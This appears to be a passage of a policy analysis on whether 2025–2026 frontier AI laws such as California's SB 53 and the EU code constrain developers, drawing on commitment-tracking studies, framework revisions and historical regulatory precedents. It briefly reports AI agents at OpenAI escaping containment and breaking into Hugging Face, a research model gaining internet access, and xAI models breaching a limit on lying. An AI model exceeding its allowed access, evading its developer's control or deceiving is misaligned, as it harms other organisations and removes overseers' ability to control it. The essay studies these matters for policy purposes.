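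Planning duties could have a similar effect on frontier developers where improvements cost little. A company that has to write down how it isolates its test machines may discover that some of them can reach the internet. Bennear's result gives much less reason to expect that writing a plan would lead a company to hold back a profitable model. Factories also had to report how many pounds of each chemical they released, and nobody has a comparable measure of catastrophic risk.

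### Promises compared with conduct

Researchers have not been able to compare frontier developers with and without a law, as Bennear did with factories, so they have had to work from what companies publish.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 yes-or-no questions to score 16 companies on public evidence that they kept the eight promises of 2023. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent. Scores were lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

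A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some high scores are just as uninformative, because several companies met the watermarking promise by not making audio or image models. The scores also can't show whether the promise led a company to do anything it wouldn't have done anyway.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not treat whistleblowers in line with company policy. Meta, for instance, had a reasonable policy but was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely before outsiders finished testing it.

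The institute writes that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful. It also campaigns on AI risk, and one reviewer runs Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation, but neither fact explains the largest gap in the evidence. The panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment using information collected up to 3 June. About a week before that date, OpenAI staff had noticed the first of the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion, but the panel's seven specialists had no way of knowing this, even with a large file of evidence.

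### Frameworks compared with their purpose

Researchers can study companies' frameworks more easily than their conduct because the frameworks are public. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and nine scored zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. A framework that combined the best passages from all 12 would have scored 54 percent, so companies could raise their scores considerably by adopting parts of one another's frameworks.

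The benchmark is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. They judged only whether a framework contains a commitment, so a company could score well with a danger threshold that is too high, or score badly while taking precautions it doesn't publish. They scored Anthropic's voluntary policy of May 2025 instead of the document Anthropic wrote for SB 53, because the policy was more comprehensive. The SB 53 document, which is legally enforceable, would probably have scored lower. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B- for its framework, so either mark alone could easily mislead a reader.

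A more basic problem, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), is that many frameworks don't explicitly link a model's abilities to the harm they could cause. A company could follow such a framework fully without anyone being able to tell how much that had reduced the risk.

xAI is an example of how a company can exchange one gap for the other. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework appeared in August without them. xAI could no longer break those limits, but the framework also did less to limit risk.

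### Changes that announcements leave out

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether such changes are typical by tracing 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the existing commitments that changed substantively, companies weakened or removed 75 percent. Including the 173 new commitments among the changes lowers that share to about 48 percent, though a new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one.

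Companies' own accounts of their revisions left out 30 percent of the changes and gave only the general area of another 34 percent. The accounts failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakening changes, compared with 52 percent of the strengthening ones. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

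The share of unclear changes was 60 percent in the revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in those after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but a large fall would probably have been visible. SB 53 lets developers justify dozens of changes with one general explanation, so Zhu proposes requiring them to list each change. Anthropic already does something similar by publishing marked-up copies of most revisions.

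Zhu's counts depend on judgement. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models disagreed most about where to draw the line between vague and clear announcements. The study also does not measure conduct, since a company can weaken a promise without changing its precautions, or leave a promise in place but ignore it.

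Still, other evidence points in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

### The argument from decoupling

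Applied to frontier AI laws, the argument runs as follows:

1. A developer benefits from having a framework, because it satisfies the law and reassures customers and officials.
2. Following a demanding framework would sometimes be expensive.
3. Outsiders can read the framework but cannot see most of what the company does.
4. The framework's goals are vague, and the company itself judges whether it has met them.
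5. Regulators, courts and customers accept the framework as good evidence of safety.
6. The company will therefore let its practice fall behind its framework or lower the framework to match its practice, and the law will change documents more than conduct.

Few people would dispute the first two premises. The premise that outsiders can observe little holds for security, containment and the internal use of models, as the events of May 2026 showed. It is weaker for released models, because anyone can test them against a precise promise such as xAI's rule on lying.

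The goals are mostly vague, judging by the scores for acceptable risk, although the EU's code of practice requires measurable tiers. In California, developers normally assess themselves, and the outside checks in Europe and Illinois only partly replace self-assessment.

The weakest premise in this argument is that authorities will accept a developer's document as compliance. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI even though it had a framework, and the European Commission found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. But American judges took decades to become deferential to employers, so it is too early to be reassured by these cases. SB 53 also builds some of that deference into law by making the developer's own framework the legal standard.

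The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the company wants to do less than it promises. If its leaders want to take the precautions, they will, and decoupling won't occur. But then the law isn't causing them to act, so either possibility is consistent with doubting that SB 53 constrains anyone.

If a law changes conduct, companies should adjust around the date it takes effect. OpenAI tightened its containment in August 2026, after its agents had attacked another company, rather than in January, when SB 53 came into force. This timing is some evidence that the law didn't change practice, though one company's response to one incident can't settle the question.

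Stricter rules would not necessarily solve the problem. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) discusses the management scholar Frank Wijen's argument that, where outsiders can't easily tell which practices work, concrete, uniform rules make organisations comply but also stop them from adapting to circumstances. Organisations can then follow the rules more closely while serving their purpose less well. This affects laws that prescribe specific tests much more than those that require outside audits or impose a broad duty of care.

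### Policies adopted for show that later bind

People inside an organisation may take a ceremonial policy seriously. A company that publishes a framework hires staff to run it, and they have a professional interest in seeing it followed. Employees can quote it when arguing with their managers, as can journalists and advocacy groups in public. Executives who approved it as a formality may then find it embarrassing to ignore.

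Equal-opportunity programmes, which Lauren Edelman studied, provide some evidence of when formal compliance changes practice. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) followed 708 private employers in the United States from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Employers that made a particular person or committee responsible for the goal saw the broadest gains, and their training programmes also worked better.

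Stelling and colleagues scored the frontier frameworks of 12 companies and gave eight a zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven a zero for internal audit. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff can report breaches anonymously. OpenAI has a safety advisory group, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it.

OpenAI's pause on Astra is the best example in support of this reply, and the complaints against the company are attempts by outsiders to hold it to its written policy. But a company can rewrite its policy, and Zhu's figures suggest that old promises are weakened more often than they are strengthened. A policy adopted for show is most likely to constrain a company if someone inside has the job of defending it when a revision is proposed. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance, but it doesn't require them to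 give anyone that job.

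## Whether codifying leading developers' practices constrains the others

Defenders of laws like SB 53 can accept that these laws mostly write down what careful companies already do, because not every company is careful. They argue that a law based on the leaders' practices adds little burden for the leaders, makes the others catch up, and stops the leaders from slipping back when competition gets harder. In a study for AEI, Bailey makes part of this argument, crediting mandated transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments.

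### A common floor and a self-written duty

Suppose someone could score developers from 0 to 1 on how much care they take, and that developers A, B and C score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. This hypothetical scale helps distinguish two kinds of law.

A law that requires every developer to score at least 0.5 requires no immediate change from A and B, but C has to improve by 0.3. If each developer adds risk equal to 1 minus its score, total risk falls from 1.4 to 1.1, or by about 21 percent, entirely because of C's improvement. The law also prevents A and B from later dropping below 0.5.

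The floor may also help A justify its precautions, which slow it down and are harder to defend the less its rivals do. The law raises the rivals' average from 0.4 to 0.55, so A goes from 0.4 above them to 0.25 above them. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's original policy failed because its requirements applied to Anthropic alone, and cites the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who said it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A common floor would weaken that excuse.

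Now suppose the law only requires each developer to publish a document and follow it. C can write a document that describes what it already does, so nobody's conduct changes at first. A must meet the commitments in its own document until it rewrites them, so the protection against retreat depends on how hard rewriting is. A also has a reason to promise 0.6 while practising 0.8, so that it can cut back later without revising its document. Anthropic and OpenAI have left themselves this kind of margin by keeping their more demanding promises in voluntary policies.

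| Developer | Score before the law | With a common floor of 0.5 | With a duty to follow its own document | Lowest score the self-written duty allows later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Whatever A's latest document promises |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Whatever B's latest document promises |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Whatever C's latest document promises |

SB 53 mostly holds developers to rules they write themselves, and the only minimum it sets for all of them concerns paperwork. It will therefore probably lead careless developers to publish more after January 2026, but not necessarily to take more care. The EU sets a higher minimum because it also requires developers to mitigate systemic risk.

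### xAI before and after the laws

xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, is the obvious company to check. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, as Fortune (2025) reported. xAI published the card about six weeks later, on 20 August, together with its first complete safety framework, the *Risk Management Framework* (2025).

California had not yet passed SB 53, but the EU's duties for general-purpose models had begun on 2 August. The timing is therefore consistent with an explanation based on European law, but also with others. Critics had attacked xAI over the missing card, and the company was six months late with a framework it had promised at Seoul.

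xAI soon broke the framework's limit on lying with a coding model, as The Information reported after the monitoring project AI Lab Watch noticed the breach. In November xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent against a limit of 50. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out on the day of the release. By then xAI was already producing both of the main documents that SB 53 would require from January, although Newsom had signed the law in September and the company may have been preparing for it.

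xAI published its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) two days before SB 53 took effect and described it as complying with the law. Zhu counts only nine material differences from the August version, most of them improvements. The new framework still allowed xAI to release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on the honesty test.

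xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) omits both numbers. It replaced the earlier version on 30 June, a month before the European Commission could enforce its rules, and borrows heavily from the EU code. xAI now promises to assess its models fully at least once a year and to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. The framework refers to "risk tiers" when explaining how xAI decides this, but gives no figures there. The figures may be in the unredacted version that xAI owes the AI Office. The public version replaces a narrow limit, which anyone with the test could check, with a broad promise that outsiders can't verify. Zhu also found no published account of the June changes, although SB 53 requires a justification within 30 days of a material change.

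xAI's model cards show both progress and backsliding. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, reports tests for harmful manipulation, which the EU code lists as a risk and SB 53 does not. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July, but SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days later. SB 53 requires the report no later than deployment. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI might have broken the law. The company had published on time in November, before SB 53 applied.

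SpaceXAI writes in both the Grok 4.5 card and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* that each card's primary purpose is to describe what the model can do. The Grok 4.5 card reports tests on hacking, biology and honesty, but has no section on loss of control, one of the four main risks in the June framework. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had complained that xAI provided no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and the card fills that gap with a test of 29 tasks that the company's own engineers face. SpaceXAI presents the result as a selling point, but it is just as useful to people worried about AI automating AI research.

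### Meta, Microsoft and Mistral

Zhu's counts allow a rough comparison between xAI and two other companies that revised their frameworks in 2026.

| Revision | Strengthened | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| Meta, version 1.1 to version 2 | 13 | 11 | 57 |
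| Microsoft, version 1 to the 2026 version | 4 | 9 | 8 |

Meta changed the most. Its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, written to meet its Seoul commitments, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The replacement, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control. Meta announced the new framework on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, along with a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes Meta's tests in all three areas and the evidence behind its decision to launch.

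There is also some evidence of new practices. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) discloses that the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold before Meta added safeguards. Meta says it then built and validated several layers of protection, judged the remaining risk moderate or lower, and released the model. Its revised framework had changed the heading for such models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Under the old version, Meta was already supposed to reduce the risk to a moderate level, so the change was a smaller retreat than the headings suggest.

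SB 53 could explain part of this. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, so a framework without that risk would have looked incomplete. But Meta had also moved its most advanced work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offered Muse Spark through its own products instead of as a download. A company can put filters around a model it runs itself, so many of the new safeguards would have been practical with or without a law. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised Meta's overall grade only from D to D+ and still wanted measurable thresholds and a way to audit the framework.

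Microsoft is the clearest documented case of a regulation changing a framework, and the change was for the worse. The company used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU code both require a yearly review. The loss is minor, but it shows that a legal minimum can lead a more careful company to lower its commitments towards that minimum, an effect that the simple model of law as a floor leaves out.

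Mistral, the leading European developer, signed the EU code. But by the time the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, it had found no safety framework published by Mistral, and it ranked the company last of nine. The code does not always require publication, so Mistral might have sent a framework only to the AI Office. The EU's rules could therefore have changed Mistral's practices without outsiders knowing, but there is no public evidence that they did.

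The laws plausibly led these companies to produce several new documents and to cover some of the topics in them. The evidence that the laws made any company take more care is much weaker. It is strongest for Meta, where the law is one of several likely causes, and poor for xAI, the company that a legal minimum should have affected most.

### Developers outside the floor

A floor can't lift a developer that the law doesn't cover, and some developers close to the frontier may be below the compute thresholds. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, activates 37 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word), and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Engineers usually estimate training compute at six operations per active weight per token, which gives

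6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is a third of the EU's marker for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's threshold. Newer Chinese models have probably used more computing power, but the example shows how much a developer can achieve through efficient training before either law's main duties apply. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 addresses possible future risks from smaller systems and recommends that later legislation use criteria other than computing power.

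These laws are also harder to enforce against foreign developers. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer isn't limited to American companies, so a Chinese developer with a model above the threshold could fall under it. California's Attorney General would still struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States. The European Commission is better placed because it can recall a model from the EU market. But DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish weights that anyone can download, and a recall wouldn't delete copies people already have.

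This gap matters more as these developers catch up. The Center for AI Safety reported in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had moved closer to the best American models but generally did not match them. Chinese developers must follow Chinese rules, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai largely reflected those rules, since none of the three had published a framework.

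If the earlier example also includes a developer D, which scores 0.1 and is outside the law's reach, the total risk before the law rises to 2.3. Lifting C to 0.5 then reduces the total by 13 percent instead of 21. This assumes D is as dangerous as the others, which is too pessimistic if its models are months behind. The delay gives time for defences such as software patches, but an ability that American companies guard carefully today may be available to download without safeguards next year.

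SB 53's exemption for developers with low revenue is an easier gap to close. The EU's rules have no revenue test, and California could replace its revenue test with one based on spending, like the one in the original RAISE Act.

Even the best-known companies have models that the minimum requirements barely cover. SB 53 requires no public report on a model that only the developer's staff use, and lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers such models. A company that finds the release rules too burdensome can therefore keep its best model for internal use, including building the next one. That might protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would not protect them from a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July.

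### Whether the leaders benefit from regulating their rivals

If a law requires what the leaders already do, their rivals bear most of the cost. Critics suspect that this is why some leaders support such laws. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, warns that the stricter rules OpenAI proposed in August could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Newcomers would need more staff, monitoring technology, policies and committees. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and his company sells AI control systems, so he is unlikely to oppose spending on them.

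OpenAI has made the same argument. A year earlier, when it was lobbying for fewer state requirements, it wrote to Newsom about compliance burdens: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Its change of position could equally reflect a search for advantage or, because it had just lost control of its own agents, a wish for its competitors to face the same expensive precautions.

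Complying with SB 53 costs too little to protect leading developers from competition. If compliance took ten full-time employees at $400,000 each, it would cost $4 million a year. That is 0.8 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.008 percent for one with $50 billion. The smaller company would spend a hundred times more of its revenue, but 0.8 percent would not keep it out of the market, and most start-ups are exempt. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic cited the exemption for smaller companies and the flexibility of the rules as reasons for endorsing the law.

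Stricter rules could cost far more, though not all of the added cost would favour large companies. Fixed costs, such as a compliance team, weigh most on small firms, but monitoring that raises computing costs by a fifth does so for firms of every size. The leaders' strongest rivals, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, can afford both kinds of cost, and Chinese developers that publish their weights might escape them, so stricter rules would be an odd way for a leader to protect its position.

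Disclosure can burden a particular rival for other reasons. xAI sued California at the end of 2025 over AB 2013, the law on training data, which suggests that the company finds the law burdensome. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation fears a ruling broad enough to undo disclosure laws in three states, though the group's spokesperson thinks xAI will probably lose. Developers have less reason to challenge SB 53, since it lets them redact trade secrets from what they publish.

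It is hard to argue both that SB 53 changes nothing and that it holds back the leading developers' competitors. If the law burdens those competitors enough to hold them back, it is making them do something. Both criticisms can be right only if the burden is all paperwork that does nothing for safety, and the paperwork would have to be extensive to hold a company back.

### Restraint above the floor

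The most striking acts of restraint in 2026 came from leading developers, and no authority ordered any of them. OpenAI first paused work on Astra and some reinforcement learning in August. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described that pause in its November account of how it manages frontier risk.

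On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. OpenAI had been repairing its containment after a failure, but Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

SB 53 would not have required any of these decisions, since neither company's legal framework commits it to such a pause and California can't order one. The EU code comes closer. Its rule on acceptable risk might have obliged OpenAI to stop in September, but only if OpenAI itself had judged the risk unacceptable and if the Act covers models still in training.

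Law may have influenced the companies without requiring them to act. Nine days before OpenAI's September pause, the Commission had publicly mentioned recalls, and California's Attorney General announced his investigation the same month. By late November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and several advocacy groups were suing it. Nobody outside the companies can say how much any of this affected their decisions, and the escapes alone would have given OpenAI ample reason to stop.

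The pauses show that a leading developer can tolerate a delay of a few weeks. That weakens the claim that competition makes any unilateral delay impossible. In July, the Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said they could support a slowdown, but only if other companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. None had committed to going first, but Anthropic has now gone first on a small scale.

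The benefit is also small, because nothing requires Google, Meta, SpaceXAI or Moonshot to wait too. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. In the earlier example, if A voluntarily raises its score from 0.8 to 0.9, total risk falls by only 0.1, a third of the reduction from the floor raising C's score. The gap between A and its rivals also widens again, which gives A a stronger reason to give up.

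A law could make restraint last longer by requiring it of every developer at once, so that a company that slowed down would not fall behind the others. No law in force does this. Anthropic may resume training whenever it likes, and the main legal limit on this choice is that it must not mislead the public or its investors about what it is doing.

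## Whether weak laws lead to stronger ones

The weakness of the current laws can look like a reason for people worried about AI to leave policy alone. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The frontier AI laws enacted so far have not constrained the leading developers.
2. Future laws will be much like them.
3. Extra effort on policy will therefore achieve little.
4. People who could do either should therefore choose technical work, such as research on monitoring and controlling AI models.

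Writers tend to accept only parts of this argument. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, comes close to its conclusion in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He wants researchers to prepare for a company that takes few precautions and has perhaps ten employees who care about catastrophic risk, by developing safety techniques that those ten could put in place. That plan makes most sense if no law will force the company to do more, but Shlegeris doesn't argue that policy work is futile. Raemon, a commenter on Moses's overview of California politics, expects safety requirements to be "more like a speedbump than a real delay", but would rather slow down training, which is also largely a matter of policy. Moses draws the opposite conclusion from the weakness of current law and is looking for work in state politics.

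The record supports a cautious version of the starting claim. No public evidence shows that SB 53 has changed a leading developer's decision to train or release a dangerous model. But the law has probably changed what some companies publish, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months. A list of weak laws can't establish the argument's other steps, which are a prediction, a claim about what more work would achieve, and a comparison with technical research.

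### Two accounts of what a weak law does

The prediction depends partly on how a weak law affects later politics. Supporters of SB 53 see it as a stepping stone. Ziosi and her co-authors expect it to produce evidence that later policymakers can use, including those in Washington. They also list what California still has to do, such as increasing its supply of evaluators and responding to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI. A law gives agencies a reason to hire people who understand the subject, and Michael Chen, one of Ziosi's co-authors, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. It also gives legislators a text to amend, which is easier than writing a bill from scratch.

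According to the displacement account, a weak law satisfies the demand for a strong one. Politicians can say they have dealt with the problem, voters stop asking about it, and companies that have built their compliance around the existing rules resist new ones. This is close to Murray Edelman's view of symbolic legislation. Even Ziosi and her co-authors write that California's early choices "will ground how California manages risks for years to come", which is a benefit only if those choices are sound.

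The accounts differ most clearly about what happens after a disaster or scandal. If weak laws are stepping stones, we should expect reformers to be able to use the existing law's data, staff or text to get a stronger one. If weak laws displace strong ones, we should expect officials to cite the existing law as a reason not to act.

### Food and drugs, 1906 to 1938

The US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was partly a disclosure law. It banned adulterated and mislabelled products and required makers of medicines to declare certain dangerous ingredients, such as morphine and alcohol. Makers did not have to test a medicine before selling it. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on false labels covered claims about a drug's ingredients but not a claim that it cured cancer. In 1912 Congress extended the ban to false claims about a drug's effects, but only if the seller intended to defraud,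 and prosecutors found that intent hard to prove.

Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collected examples of harmful products that the Act allowed. In 1933 they displayed them in an exhibition that became known as the Chamber of Horrors, and Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the Act. Makers of patent medicines fought the bill, which stalled for almost five years.

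In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA's inspectors recovered most of the stock, but they could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress then required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938.

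The 1906 Act did help lead to a stronger law. Enforcing it gave the FDA's inspectors experience and a list of its gaps, and most of a replacement was ready when the deaths occurred. But Congress took 27 years to begin considering a replacement, and the most important requirement came from the disaster, not from anything companies had disclosed on their labels.

### Air pollution, 1963 to 1970

Air pollution law moved much faster. The Clean Air Act of December 1963 mainly funded research and state programmes. If pollution crossed a state border, federal officials had to call a conference and then hold a hearing before they could sue. Before 1970 they took only one polluter to court, a rendering plant in Maryland whose smell drifted into Delaware.

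Congress authorised federal limits on car exhaust in 1965 and told the states to set air quality standards in 1967. The legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued in 1985 that industry had helped bring about both laws. Carmakers, for example, came to accept federal rules because they feared having to meet different rules in every state. The 1967 law barred every state except California from setting its own standards for new cars.

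The states did little with their new responsibilities, and the Supreme Court later called their response "disappointing". Public concern grew after an oil spill off Santa Barbara in 1969, and about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. Senator Edmund Muskie, who had led the work on the earlier laws, was a likely challenger to President Richard Nixon in 1972. Researchers working for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader attacked Muskie's record as weak, and the two politicians competed to support a tougher law.

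Nixon signed the Clean Air Act of 1970 on 31 December. It directed the new Environmental Protection Agency to set national air quality standards, required carmakers to cut emissions of major pollutants by 90 percent within about five years, and let citizens sue to enforce it. John Dwyer later used its section on hazardous pollutants as his example of symbolic legislation.

No single disaster explains the 1970 law. Seven years of poor results under weak laws had made it hard to argue that the states would solve the problem. In both histories, though, public alarm got the stronger law passed, and the existing law mostly affected what legislators put in it.

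### Weak laws that stayed weak

Food and air pollution are well-known cases because they ended in strong laws, so they aren't evidence of how often weak laws lead to strong ones. Cosmetics are a counterexample. The 1938 Act covered them too, but more lightly, and Congress didn't let the FDA order the recall of a dangerous cosmetic until 2022. Lobbying law has strengthened even less. Congress required lobbyists to register and report their spending in 1946, the Supreme Court narrowed the duty in 1954, and the law that replaced it in 1995 was another disclosure law.

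Existing laws can also get weaker. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law before the original took effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. To estimate how often weak laws lead to stronger ones, someone would have to pick a sample of weak laws without knowing how they turned out, then follow all of them.

### OpenAI's request

California's shock came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, but on 21 August it asked the state to strengthen the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to do so.

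OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the earlier escapes in May and June.

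The request also fits the displacement account in one respect. A company that expects new rules may prefer small amendments to a mild law over a new bill, much as carmakers preferred one federal standard to many state ones. According to The Next Web, OpenAI hopes that compatible state laws will eventually become a national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI mocked the company's name for this strategy but welcomed the request, because many policymakers still don't realise that a model can be dangerous before its release. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had wanted to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

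OpenAI requested the changes ten days before the legislative session ended, and legislators did not make them. The company has since backed other measures, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. But WilmerHale reports that executives of top AI companies met President Trump at the end of September to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation. Companies' requests to California legislators are therefore an unreliable guide to which federal rules they will accept.

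### Voluntary auditors and the September order

On 9 September Newsom signed the two audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" to check AI systems for safety risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If they do and someone later sues them, a court may take the audit into account, but the audit doesn't settle liability. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California would have its own audit rules while national and international standards were still developing.

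SB 813 does not constrain any frontier developer by itself, and a company could use a voluntary audit to argue that it doesn't need a compulsory one. But a shortage of qualified auditors was one of the main objections to the audit requirement that legislators removed from SB 53, and state-approved auditors would help to answer that objection.

Nine days later Newsom used the new law in just this way. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he told state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether the law should require:

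- large developers to let verification organisations work inside their labs
- independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already produce
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
- reports of a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that had recently come to light

The order also moved up work on the auditor registry by 13 months, to December 2027. It imposed no new duty on developers. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one.

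Three of the four questions build on SB 53 or SB 813, as the stepping-stone account predicts. The fourth, on a kill switch, goes back to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes his change of mind to public alarm over the technology. A failed bill can therefore also provide text for later measures, so Newsom's order doesn't show that California needed to enact a weak law first.

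To justify the order, Newsom cited the hacking by AI agents and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. This evidence did not come from SB 53 either. The state learned about the agents from public disclosures, not from reports under the law. So far, SB 53 has helped reformers mainly through its visible failures and by giving them definitions and an office to build on.

### The November recommendations

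Newsom's administration published its 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which go well beyond the questions in the September order.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | September order | November report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | Consider a kill switch with outside checks | Verified shutdown protocols; the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
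| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Consider auditors inside labs and verified safety documents | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Events that raise the risk of critical harm | Consider adding loss-of-control incidents | Broader reporting |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | No question | Baseline standards that the state sets for all AI companies |
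| AI that designs its own successors | No specific rule | No question | State power to cap its development and use |

A state-set standard would remove the central weakness of SB 53, that developers write their own rules. How much it would constrain them depends on the penalties, the level of the standard and other details that the legislature has yet to settle. The proposed cap is only a standby power. *Newsom*, a campaign page from AI Special Session, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners want a cap now because they fear the danger will become clear too late.

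The politics also changed quickly. In September, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither candidate for governor would commit to firm policies on AI safety. In November the winner, Xavier Becerra, promised to act in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes him as saying that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises".

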